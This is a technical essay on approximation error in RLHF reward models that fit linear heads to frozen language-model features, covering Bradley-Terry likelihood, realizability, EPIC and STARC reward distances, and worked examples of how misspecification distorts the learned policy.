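# Approximation error in reward models built on pretrained features, and what it does to guarantees about the learned policy

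## Reward models with frozen features and a linear head

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their output. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that gives every response a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The scores are a proxy for the true reward r*, which is whatever the designers want the language model to maximise and cannot be observed directly.

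Much of the mathematical theory of RLHF treats the reward model as a linear function of fixed features from a pretrained language model. If the true reward is not linear in those features, some error remains however much preference data the developers collect. This is called the approximation error, and many guarantees about the final language model depend on the assumption that it is zero.

### From comparisons to probabilities

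*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the usual procedure into supervised fine-tuning, generation of preference data, reward modelling, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. A language model is treated as a policy π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning starts from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the policy produced by supervised fine-tuning.

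A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset of human feedback in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer. The label records only which answer was preferred, not by how much or why.

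To get from such labels to a numerical reward, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of preferring y to y′ is the logistic function of the reward difference:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Annotators make mistakes under this model, but their error rate depends only on the reward gap, so a statistician can recover the gap from repeated noisy choices.

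Adding any amount b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x does not change the model's preference probabilities, so comparisons identify only reward differences within a prompt. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a policy that must keep some group's expected reward above a floor, and they point out that an absolute floor has no meaning until someone fixes the origin of the reward scale.

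### The feature map and the head

A transformer language model turns the tokens of a prompt x and response y into vectors, and its last layer converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove that last layer and keep the final vector, a list of d numbers, as the feature map φ(x,y). A linear reward head then assigns the score θᵀφ(x,y), where θ is a weight vector of the same length. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) describes a reward model as "essentially a language model with a linear head".

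There is more than one way to get a single vector from a whole response. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes the hidden state at the end-of-sequence token. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the last-layer hidden states over the response's tokens and shrinks the result with a fixed random projection. Liu and colleagues list the hidden state's length d as 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. With LLaMA 7B frozen, the reward model therefore has about four thousand trainable parameters and seven billion fixed ones.

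Now write z for the feature difference φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′), with the preferred response first. Under the Bradley-Terry model a head θ assigns probability σ(θᵀz) to the label that the annotator gave. Training picks the θ that makes all n labels jointly most probable, or equivalently minimises the average negative log-likelihood

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(θᵀzᵢ).

Fitting the linear head is logistic regression on the feature differences zᵢ. The Hessian of the loss is (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(θᵀzᵢ). Each term is positive semidefinite, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is global.

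Take away the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and what remains is the comparison covariance,

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The matrix Σ shows which directions of feature space the comparisons cover, and it defines the norm ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv). If v is the difference between two heads, then ‖v‖²_Σ is the average squared difference between the reward gaps they predict, over the pairs in the dataset. Two heads that differ only in a direction that no pair covers have distance zero, however large the difference.

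### Why theorists freeze the features

Later work has mostly followed the analysis that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao set up in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They assume the feature map φ is known and fixed, and note that φ usually comes from removing the last layer of a language model. They analyse the training recipe of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, and explain in a footnote that it could also train φ during reward learning, but they fix φ for simplicity.

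With φ fixed and a linear head, the loss is convex and only d coordinates are unknown, which is a problem statisticians already know how to solve. Zhu and colleagues also tried the general case, where the reward is a smooth but nonlinear function of its parameters. Their bound on the parameter error then has an extra term that is proportional to the reward's curvature in those parameters and does not shrink as n grows. They show that the true parameters still minimise the loss with infinite data, but they leave open how to get a finite-sample bound that goes to zero.

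In practice, most reward models do not keep their features frozen. Liu and colleagues write the reward model as linear in φ for exposition, but note that modern systems train the parameters end-to-end. The features therefore change during training, in response to the same preference labels that determine the head. Latham and Moharrami warn that the standard confidence bound does not automatically carry over to jointly trained or overparameterised reward models. A theorem about frozen features is best read as a result about a simpler kind of model than most deployed reward models.

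Some reward models do train only a linear head on frozen features. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports strong results from one that uses vision-language features. The set-up describes such models literally, so the only remaining doubt is whether the true reward is linear in those features.

### What holds when the true reward is linear

Realizability is the assumption that some head θ* reproduces the true reward exactly, r*(x,y) = θ*ᵀφ(x,y). Under it, Zhu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood head θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

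‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ).

Here C is a universal constant, B bounds the length of θ, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. If the data has good coverage, λ can be zero, and the error is then of order √(d/n).

Because θ̂ minimises the loss, its loss is no higher than that of θ*. The loss also curves upward around θ* by at least γ times the squared Σ-distance, so θ̂ can lie far from θ* only if the loss has a steep slope at θ*. That slope is an average of n terms, each a feature difference multiplied by the gap between the label and its predicted probability. If θ* gives the correct probabilities, each gap averages to zero, and the slope shrinks like √(d/n). This step requires realizability, because without it no θ* gives the correct probabilities.

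For d = 4,096, √(d/n) is about 0.20 with 100,000 comparisons and 0.064 with a million. The bound also scales with 1/γ, where γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)) is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take when features have length at most L. (The exponents contain LB in the lemma as printed, but 2LB in its proof and in the restatement by Latham and Moharrami.) 1/γ is about 9.5 when LB = 1 and about 405 when LB = 3. It grows because near-certain preferences carry little information about the size of the reward gap. If one response wins 99.9% of the time, it is hard to tell a large gap from a very large one with a few hundred labels.

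A policy can be poor even when the error in the Σ norm is small. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the policy loss, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained, stays large. Their example has one prompt, four possible responses, and true head θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
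| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The best response is a₄. Only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ gives information about the first coordinate of θ. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), about 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first coordinate positive, a₁ or a₂ gets the top score, and a policy that picks the top-scoring response has a loss of at least 1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ do not correct this. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected policy loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

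The proof as written uses a concentration step that requires n above 500, but the result also holds for smaller n. A direct calculation shows that the first coordinate can fail to be positive only if a₁ wins more than four-fifths of at least six comparisons with a₂, which never has a probability much above 2%. The expected loss is at least about 0.26.

They propose a pessimistic method that scores each policy by the worst reward it gets from any head statistically compatible with the data, meaning any θ within the error bound of θ̂. For a linear reward, this is the estimated score minus a penalty equal to the error bound times the policy's coverage factor. The coverage factor is the length, measured in the inverse of Σ, of the policy's average feature vector minus a baseline vector. It is large for a policy that relies on directions the data rarely cover. In the example, as long as the set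 of compatible heads contains θ*, the pessimistic score of a₂ cannot exceed its true reward of −1, and that of a₁ cannot exceed −0.9, regardless of the stray label. Response a₄ gets only a small penalty even though it was never compared with anything, because its feature vector (0, 1, 0) is exactly the difference between a₁ and a₂, which the data cover n − 1 times.

The pessimistic policy loses at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) multiplied by the coverage factor of the best policy. Because only the best policy's coverage matters, the data need not cover every bad response the optimiser might find. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when d exceeds 6 and n is large enough, every method loses at least on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage factor is at most Λ. Pessimism therefore attains the best possible rate in d, n and Λ, up to constants.

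### Turning a reward into a policy

Nobody runs this pessimistic algorithm on a full-size language model as it stands, and a language model in any case produces a distribution over responses where the theory above picks one. The usual objective has the policy maximise the learned reward r̂ minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

E[r̂(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. For a fixed prompt this expression equals −β KL(π ‖ π_r̂) plus a quantity that does not depend on π, where

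π_r̂(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π_r̂ is the maximiser. It is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β) and normalised by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.9 and response B probability 0.1, and the reward model scores B higher by 2. The optimal policy picks B 45% of the time at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.5, and 99.7% at β = 0.25. With a small β, the policy almost always picks the highest-scoring response, and with a large β it stays close to the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism because it keeps the policy near the region that the data cover.

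Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, avoids this by approaching the optimum through many small updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids it by solving the formula above for the reward and fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs, since Z(x) cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

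Best-of-N sampling needs no policy training. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1 this is the reference policy, and a larger N means stronger optimisation. At N = 64, the returned response has a 47% chance of being in the top 1% of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by the reward model.

A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is an average over the pairs in the test set, whereas best-of-N selection depends on the model's scores for the few top candidates. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that higher preference accuracy did not always improve best-of-N selection, and that retraining on verified outputs of the policy improved caption selection while benchmark accuracy fell.

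### Realizability in current theory

Exact linearity remains a standard assumption, and four papers from 2026 each state it as their Assumption 2. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, call the linear reward assumption "widely used" and adopt it, although they criticise earlier theory for requiring more data coverage than high-dimensional models provide. Zhang and colleagues call theirs "Linear Realizability" and use it to prove that their measure of uncertainty bounds the error in a reward gap. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) defends the assumption as consistent with common practice. That supports modelling the reward as a linear layer on a learned representation, but it is weaker support for the claim that the true reward has that form.

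Latham and Moharrami make the same assumption and are the most careful about what it involves. The feature map can be any nonlinear function, such as a frozen neural encoder, but fitting a linear head to it does not establish that the true reward is linear in those features. They note that if it is not, the error bounds must also account for approximation error, which need not vanish with more preference data. How much of the √(d/n) guarantee, and of the policy bound that depends on it, still holds when no linear head reproduces r*?

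## Defining the approximation error

If no linear head reproduces the true reward, a head θ can still account for part of it. For any θ, and any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt,

r*(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y) + c(x) + η(x,y),

where the residual η is whatever remains. The approximation error is the size of the smallest residual that any choice of θ and c can leave. One measure of that size is the worst-case error, the largest residual over all prompts and responses:

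ε∞ = min over θ, c of max over x, y of |η(x,y)|.

The other is the average error, the root-mean-square residual:

ε₂ = min over θ, c of √(E[η(x,y)²]),

where the prompts come from a stated distribution and the responses from the reference policy π_ref. Neither formula contains the preference data, so collecting more comparisons changes neither number.

### Why each prompt has its own constant

Adding the same amount b(x) to every reward for a prompt x does not change the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, proves that it does not change the optimal KL-regularised policy either. Every weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β) is multiplied by the same factor exp(b(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are divided by the normaliser Z(x). Policy loss also stays the same, because the expected rewards of the best policy and the policy obtained both increase by b(x).

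Some definitions omit the per-prompt constant c(x). *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines a mismatch coefficient ε_app as a bound on the largest gap between r* and a linear reward. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have rewards 0.1 and 0.2, and the two responses to another have 0.8 and 0.9. The features are a constant 1 and an indicator of the better response. A weight of 0.1 on the indicator gives the correct difference between the two rewards for each prompt, so ε∞ is zero. Without a constant for each prompt, the best linear reward is off by 0.35. The paper's bound on policy loss includes the term 2ε_app, which is 0.7 here, although no policy can lose more than 0.1 on either prompt.

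The constant c(x) also relates both errors to the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt. For the worst-case error, the best c(x) centres the range of each prompt's residuals at zero, so the head that attains ε∞ predicts the gap to within 2ε∞. For the average error, the best c(x) is the prompt's mean residual, so ε₂² is the average within-prompt variance of the residuals. The mean squared error in the predicted gap between two independently drawn responses is therefore 2ε₂².

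### Worst case and average

With the best head, the expected true reward of any policy differs from its expected score (plus the prompt constants) by at most ε∞, however far the policy is from π_ref. But nobody can measure ε∞, because that would require knowing the true reward of every possible response.

To estimate ε₂, one can draw several responses per prompt from π_ref, score them with a proxy for r*, subtract each prompt's mean from both scores and features, and regress the centered scores on the centered features. The residuals should come from held-out prompts, because a regression with 4,096 features can fit almost any 4,096 points. The estimate applies only to the distribution from which the responses were drawn.

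The two numbers can differ greatly. Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, and a single feature measures how much detail each contains.

| Response | Feature | True reward | Probability under π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answer with explanation | 1 | 2 | just under 0.5 |
| Answer with heavy padding | 2 | 0 | one in a million |

The head θ = 2 fits the two common responses exactly and overrates the padded one by 4. Its root-mean-square error is 4 × √0.000001, so ε₂ is about 0.004. A flat line at height 1 has a worst-case error of 1, which is the smallest possible because a straight line cannot rise and then fall.

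A sample of 10,000 responses would miss the padded answer 99% of the time, and the estimate of ε₂ would then be zero. But the head that is best on average gives that answer the highest score of the three.

This head also misjudges one reward gap by 4, twice the limit of 2ε∞ that holds for the head with the smallest worst-case error. A small ε∞ means that a good head exists, but training may not find it. Preference training minimises neither measure and in general converges to a different head, with limit parameter θ₀.

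### Two rewards that a linear head cannot fit

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have identical features, but their true rewards differ by Δ. Any head gives both the same score, and c(x) shifts both by the same amount. The two residuals therefore differ by Δ, so at least one has size Δ/2 or more. Hence ε∞ ≥ Δ/2 for every head on this feature map.

More labels on this pair do not help, because the feature difference z is the zero vector and the model predicts a 50% preference for every θ. If Δ = 2, annotators prefer the better response 88% of the time, but each of their labels contributes a zero term to both the gradient of the loss and the comparison covariance Σ.

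Exact collisions may be rare in a space with thousands of dimensions, but near collisions also force an error when θ has bounded length. Two long proofs that differ only in one minus sign could nearly collide. If the two feature vectors are a distance δ apart and θ has length at most B, the scores differ by at most Bδ, and the worst-case error is at least (Δ − Bδ)/2. With Δ = 2, B = 3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at least 0.85. A longer θ could separate the two scores, but it would also magnify every other small difference along that direction.

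The exclusive-or reward is a different kind of failure, because here the features do tell all the responses apart. Let u and v be two binary features of a response, and let the true reward be 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Any linear score satisfies

score(0,0) + score(1,1) = score(0,1) + score(1,0),

whereas the true rewards add up to 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The best linear fit is a constant ½, so ε∞ = ½. If the four combinations are equally common, ε₂ is also ½, which is the full standard deviation of the reward, and the features explain none of it. Adding the product uv as a third feature brings both errors to zero, since r* = u + v − 2uv.

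The same thing happens when one of the features belongs to the prompt. Suppose some users ask for a short answer and others for a long one, and the reward is 1 for complying. With separate features for the request and for the length of the response, a linear head must give length the same weight for every prompt. If 90% of users ask for short answers and the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often, least squares gives length a weight of −0.8. The head then scores the short answer higher for everyone, including the 10% who asked for a long one. ε₂ falls to 0.3 because those users are few, while ε∞ stays at ½. A transformer's last hidden state depends on prompt and response together, so it may already contain the product of the two features, but if the features are frozen, this depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

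A learner can do much better with one feature map than with another even when both have zero approximation error. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy numerical reward. It compares feature maps that are all exactly realizable and have the same dimension and the same bound on the parameter's length, and finds that the learner's cumulative loss differs greatly between them. For the standard algorithm LinUCB, which picks the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate, the loss stops growing only if the features of the optimal actions span the whole space. Coverage plays a similar role in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues, although preference data is a different setting.

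### Other sources of error

Liu and colleagues write the true utility as the learned reward plus a single error term. That term has several causes. Let θ̂ be the head that minimises the loss on n comparisons, and θ̃ the head at which training actually stops. Then

r* − θ̃ᵀφ − c = (r* − θ₀ᵀφ − c) + (θ₀ − θ̂)ᵀφ + (θ̂ − θ̃)ᵀφ.

The brackets on the right are, in order, the residual that would remain with unlimited data, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Label noise contributes to the estimation error. θ₀ itself changes if the model of how people choose is wrong, or if the labels reflect something other than what the designers want.

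| Source of error | Do more comparisons remove it? | Do better features remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No | Yes |
| Estimation error | Yes | No, though fewer features reduce it |
| Optimisation error | No, but more training steps do | No |
| Label noise | Yes, it averages out | No |
| Wrong preference model | No | No, if each response still gets one score |
| Labellers and designers want different things | No | No |

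Estimation error is measured against the best available head, not against the true reward r*. For example, the bound in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) limits how much the average loss on n comparisons can differ from the expected loss, for all parameters at once. The fitted model's expected loss then exceeds the lowest in its class by at most twice that limit. This argument holds whether the class contains r* or nothing close to it.

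Nika and colleagues prove a bound on the optimisation error of gradient descent on the reward loss. After t steps, the squared Σ-distance to the minimiser is at most a constant times (1 − 1/n)ᵗ, where n is the number of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons, this bound halves about every 69,000 steps. The bound shrinks more slowly as n grows, so for a fixed number of steps, a larger dataset can reduce estimation error but leave more optimisation error.

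Label noise is harmless in the limit of infinite data only if it follows the Bradley-Terry model. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways the whole model can be wrong. Either r* lies outside the chosen class of rewards, which is approximation error, or the preference probabilities are not the assumed function of a reward difference. They list intransitive preferences, dependence on context and inconsistent choices as reasons to expect the second.

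Intransitivity is the clearest case. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits a 70% preference with a reward gap of 0.85, but the three gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. With equal numbers of each comparison, maximum likelihood gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% everywhere. Perfect features for A, B and C do not change this, because the model still gives each response a single number.

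Bradley-Terry allows for random choices, but it cannot represent a population whose members differ in how random they are. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the reward gap by a reliability parameter for each annotator. Suppose half the annotators follow Bradley-Terry and half click at random, and that A's reward exceeds B's by 2 and B's exceeds C's by 2. The pooled data show A preferred to B 69% of the time and A preferred to C 74% of the time. Bradley-Terry converts these rates to gaps of 0.80 and 1.05, although the second should be twice the first. The ranking is still correct in this example, but the sizes of the gaps are wrong, and the KL-regularised policy depends on those sizes.

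Ye and colleagues also train a more flexible auxiliary model of preferences and use it to reduce the variance of the fitted reward. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, evaluators favoured 77–81% of the resulting responses over those of the baselines. According to their theory, the variance reduction vanishes when the usual model is correctly specified, so the gain is some evidence that this model is wrong, though the fault could lie in the reward class or the preference model. The correction doesn't change the limit parameter or the misspecification term in their formula for expected policy loss. It improves only the terms that shrink with n.

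The last source of error is a difference between what the labels reward and what the designers want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as αq + (1−α)s, where q is the true probability that a response is acceptable and s is a spurious component. If α = 0.4, a correct but hesitant response with q = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0.4, while a wrong but confident one with q = 0 and s = 1 gets 0.6. If the reference policy produces each half the time and the KL penalty has strength 0.1, the optimised policy gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. The reward could still look accurate in training if confident answers there were mostly correct. The paper attributes the spurious component to estimation from finite data, but the algebra is the same if the annotators themselves like confidence, and features that fit their reward perfectly would then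 reproduce the mistake.

When annotators disagree, it is unclear which function r* should be. The candidates Liu and colleagues list include an average utility, a separate utility for each subgroup and a personalised utility. The approximation error is undefined until the designers choose one.

### Distances that ignore irrelevant changes

Both ε∞ and ε₂ are in the units of the reward. Bradley-Terry gives these units a meaning, since a gap of 0.1 corresponds to the higher-reward response being preferred 52.5% of the time. But an error of 0.1 is minor if the rewards for a prompt range over 10, and it can reverse the whole ranking if they range over 0.1. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the rewards εR and −εR, which are almost equal when ε is tiny but rank all policies in opposite orders.

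*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that doesn't depend on their units and can be computed without training a policy on either. Checking a learned reward by training a policy on it can miss errors. If users prefer A to B to C, and the learned reward ranks A first but C second, the policy still picks A, and the mistake shows only when A is unavailable.

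EPIC was built for sequential tasks, where it first removes potential shaping, a family of additions to the reward that never changes the optimal policy. With a single response and no later steps, potential shaping is just a constant for each prompt, and removing it means subtracting the prompt's mean reward. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two centred rewards and reports

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

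The result is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and prompt constants, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a measure is a pseudometric rather than a metric because it must be able to assign zero distance to rewards with different numerical values.

EPIC samples actions independently of the state, which for language models would pair prompts with responses written for other prompts. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Sampling responses from π_ref for each prompt instead avoids this problem.

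With that change, the EPIC distance D is a rescaled ε₂. If s is the standard deviation of the true reward r* within prompts, the closest linear head has correlation ρ = √(1 − ε₂²/s²) with r*. For ε₂ = 0.5, D is 0.26 when s = 1 and 0.05 when s = 5. D also satisfies the triangle inequality, which helps when a stand-in is used for r*, because a reward model's distance from r* is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from r*.

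EPIC distance, like ε₂, gives little weight to errors on responses that are rarely sampled. For a single step, Gleave and colleagues bound the policy loss by 16K‖r*‖₂D, where D is the EPIC distance between the two rewards and K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy makes a response more likely than the sampling distribution does. In the example with the padded answer, D between the true reward and the head that is best on average is only 0.002. The response that this head scores highest has a sampling probability of one in a million, so K is a million and the bound is in the tens of thousands. The actual loss is 2, the largest possible for any policy.

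STARC is a family of distances between rewards. Each one removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, divides each reward by its size, and then measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss from following the wrong reward, as a share of the range of achievable reward, is at most a constant times this distance. They also prove a lower bound: for any two rewards, there are two policies for which choosing between them by the wrong reward causes a loss of at least another constant times the distance. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can have such a lower bound in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this limitation by depending on the environment.

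In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments of 32 states and 4 actions, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with policy loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. This advantage may not carry over to single responses. One difference between the two is that only STARC removes the effect of how a reward is spread over possible next states, and a single response has no next state. In that setting, EPIC is a STARC distance, up to a factor of 2, if its sampling distribution gives every response some probability. It then has both of Skalse and colleagues' guarantees, but they prove only that the constants exist. For the padded answer, the constant in the upper bound has to be at least 250 if the responses are weighted by π_ref. If all three responses are weighted equally, the distance is as large as between unrelated rewards, and a constant near 1 is enough for this pair.

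Both distances also treat a reward and its double as equivalent. That is right for a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response, but not for the KL-regularised policies used in RLHF. Under a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. This can nearly double the probability of the higher-scoring response, as in the earlier example with responses A and B. Only adding a constant for each prompt leaves a KL-regularised policy unchanged.

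That holds when the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A policy with limited parameters cannot respond to every difference in reward, so more kinds of changes to the reward may leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) identifies the rewards that lead to the same optimal policy in that case, using an approximation that is accurate when β is large. Part of the residual η may have no effect on the policy, so ε∞ and ε₂ can overstate the harm the error does to it.

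## What preference training learns when the true reward is not linear

With unlimited comparisons, the average training loss of a head θ equals its expected value over the compared pairs. Let z now be the feature difference between a pair's first and second response, whichever one the annotator preferred. Let p* be the true probability that the first response wins, and p_θ = σ(θᵀz) the probability that the head assigns to that outcome. The expected loss on the pair is

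−p* log p_θ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_θ) = KL(p* ‖ p_θ) + H(p*),

where H(p*) is the entropy of the label. The entropy doesn't depend on θ, so maximum likelihood converges to the head

θ₀ = the θ that minimises E[KL(p* ‖ p_θ)],

with the average taken over the compared pairs. Lecture notes from Stanford derive the same decomposition for any likelihood model. Halbert White set out the general theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, an article in Econometrica (1982). When the model is wrong, White shows, the estimator still has a well-defined limit, but this limit may not be the parameter of interest, and the standard significance tests are invalid.

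The last point matters for the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. Their set of heads compatible with the data shrinks around θ₀ as n grows. The set eventually excludes every other head, even one that fits the true reward better over all responses.

### Three criteria, three heads

At θ₀ the gradient of the expected loss is zero:

E[(p_θ₀ − p*) z] = 0.

The prediction error p_θ₀ − p* is zero on every pair if the true reward is linear. Otherwise, errors remain on individual pairs and cancel only in this weighted average.

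In the earlier example, 90% of users ask for a short answer, 10% ask for a long one, and complying earns a reward of 1. If every comparison pairs a short answer with a long one, the long answer wins 0.9σ(−1) + 0.1σ(1) = 31.5% of the time overall. Maximum likelihood therefore gives length a weight of log(0.315/0.685) = −0.78.

| Criterion | Weight on length if complying is worth 1 | If complying is worth 5 |
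|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case error ε∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest average error ε₂ | −0.8 | −4 |
| Maximum likelihood (θ₀) | −0.78 | −2.14 |

For small reward gaps, θ₀ is close to the head with the smallest ε₂. Near zero the logistic function is almost linear with slope ¼, and the KL divergence is about one-eighth of the squared error in the gap, so minimising it is almost the same as least squares. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this for models that give each response its own score. The limit is a least-squares fit to the log-odds of the choices, weighted by how often each pair occurs, with an error of third order in the size of the log-odds. The same expansion for a linear head gives θ₀ ≈ Σ⁻¹E[zΔ], where Δ is the true reward gap. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, this is the head that attains ε₂.

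The approximation fails for large gaps because KL divergence measures errors in probabilities rather than rewards. If the true gap is 8 and the model predicts 5, the divergence is only 0.005, since both gaps mean that one response nearly always wins. If the true gap is 0 and the model predicts 3, the error in the gap is the same size, but the divergence is 0.86, about 160 times as large. Training therefore does little to correct large reward errors on lopsided pairs.

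More data brings the fitted head closer to θ₀ whether or not the model is correctly specified. Ye and colleagues prove that the average of the fitted head over datasets approaches θ₀ at a rate of at least d/n in both cases. The distance between θ₀ and the head one would have wanted remains, however much data there is.

### How far θ₀ can lie from the best-fitting head

Let θ_b be a head that attains the worst-case error ε∞, and so predicts every reward gap to within 2ε∞. Since the logistic function has slope at most ¼, its predicted probabilities are off by at most a quarter of that:

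|σ(θ_bᵀz) − p*| ≤ ε∞/2.

The gradient of the expected loss at θ_b is g = E[(σ(θ_bᵀz) − p*) z]. Its component along any direction v satisfies

|vᵀg| ≤ (ε∞/2) E|vᵀz| ≤ (ε∞/2) ‖v‖_Σ.

The second inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, since ‖v‖²_Σ is the average of (vᵀz)² over the compared pairs. So the loss is nearly flat at θ_b, although θ_b doesn't minimise it.

Now take v = θ₀ − θ_b. With γ as before, the smallest value of p(1 − p), moving from θ_b to θ₀ raises the gradient along v by at least γ‖v‖²_Σ. The gradient is zero at θ₀, which gives

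γ‖v‖²_Σ ≤ −vᵀg ≤ (ε∞/2) ‖v‖_Σ,

and therefore

‖θ₀ − θ_b‖_Σ ≤ ε∞/(2γ).

If all reward gaps are close to zero, γ is about ¼ and the bound is about 2ε∞. With features of length at most L and heads of length at most B, the bound is 4.8ε∞ for LB = 1 and 203ε∞ for LB = 3. The large constant is often too pessimistic, because γ is calculated as if every pair had the largest possible reward gap.

For a new pair with feature difference z_new, a second use of Cauchy-Schwarz gives

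error in the predicted gap ≤ 2ε∞ + (ε∞/(2γ)) ‖z_new‖_(Σ⁻¹).

The last factor is the coverage factor of one response relative to the other. It is infinite if z_new has a component in a direction that no compared pair covers. Its root mean square over the compared pairs is √d, which is one way the number of features enters such bounds. Neither term depends on the sample size n, so more data from the same source does not reduce them.

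### A small error that reverses the ranking

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses and the model has a single feature.

| Response | Feature | True reward | Score from the best-fitting line | Score after training on A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 | −0.005 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | −0.095 | 0.1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −0.905 | 1 |

The line with slope −0.9 differs from each of the three rewards by 0.095, alternately above and below, and no other line has a smaller maximum error. So ε∞ = 0.095, which is less than a tenth of the range of the true rewards.

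Suppose annotators compare only A with B. B wins 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. The features of A and B also differ by 0.1, so with unlimited data the slope converges to +1. C's true reward is 1 below B's, a gap more than five times the best-fitting line's maximum error on a gap, 2ε∞ = 0.19. The trained head gives C the highest score, 0.9 above B, so its error on that gap is 1.9.

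The bound from the derivation is almost exact here. Σ is 0.1² = 0.01, so the two slopes are 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 apart in the Σ norm. For slopes between these two, p(1 − p) on this pair is at least 0.2494, so the distance is bounded by 0.1905. The feature difference between C and B is 0.9, nine times the difference the data cover, so the coverage factor is 9. The bound on the error is therefore 0.19 + 9 × 0.1905 = 1.904, and the actual error is 1.9. A better proof could not improve the bound much without using other information about the problem.

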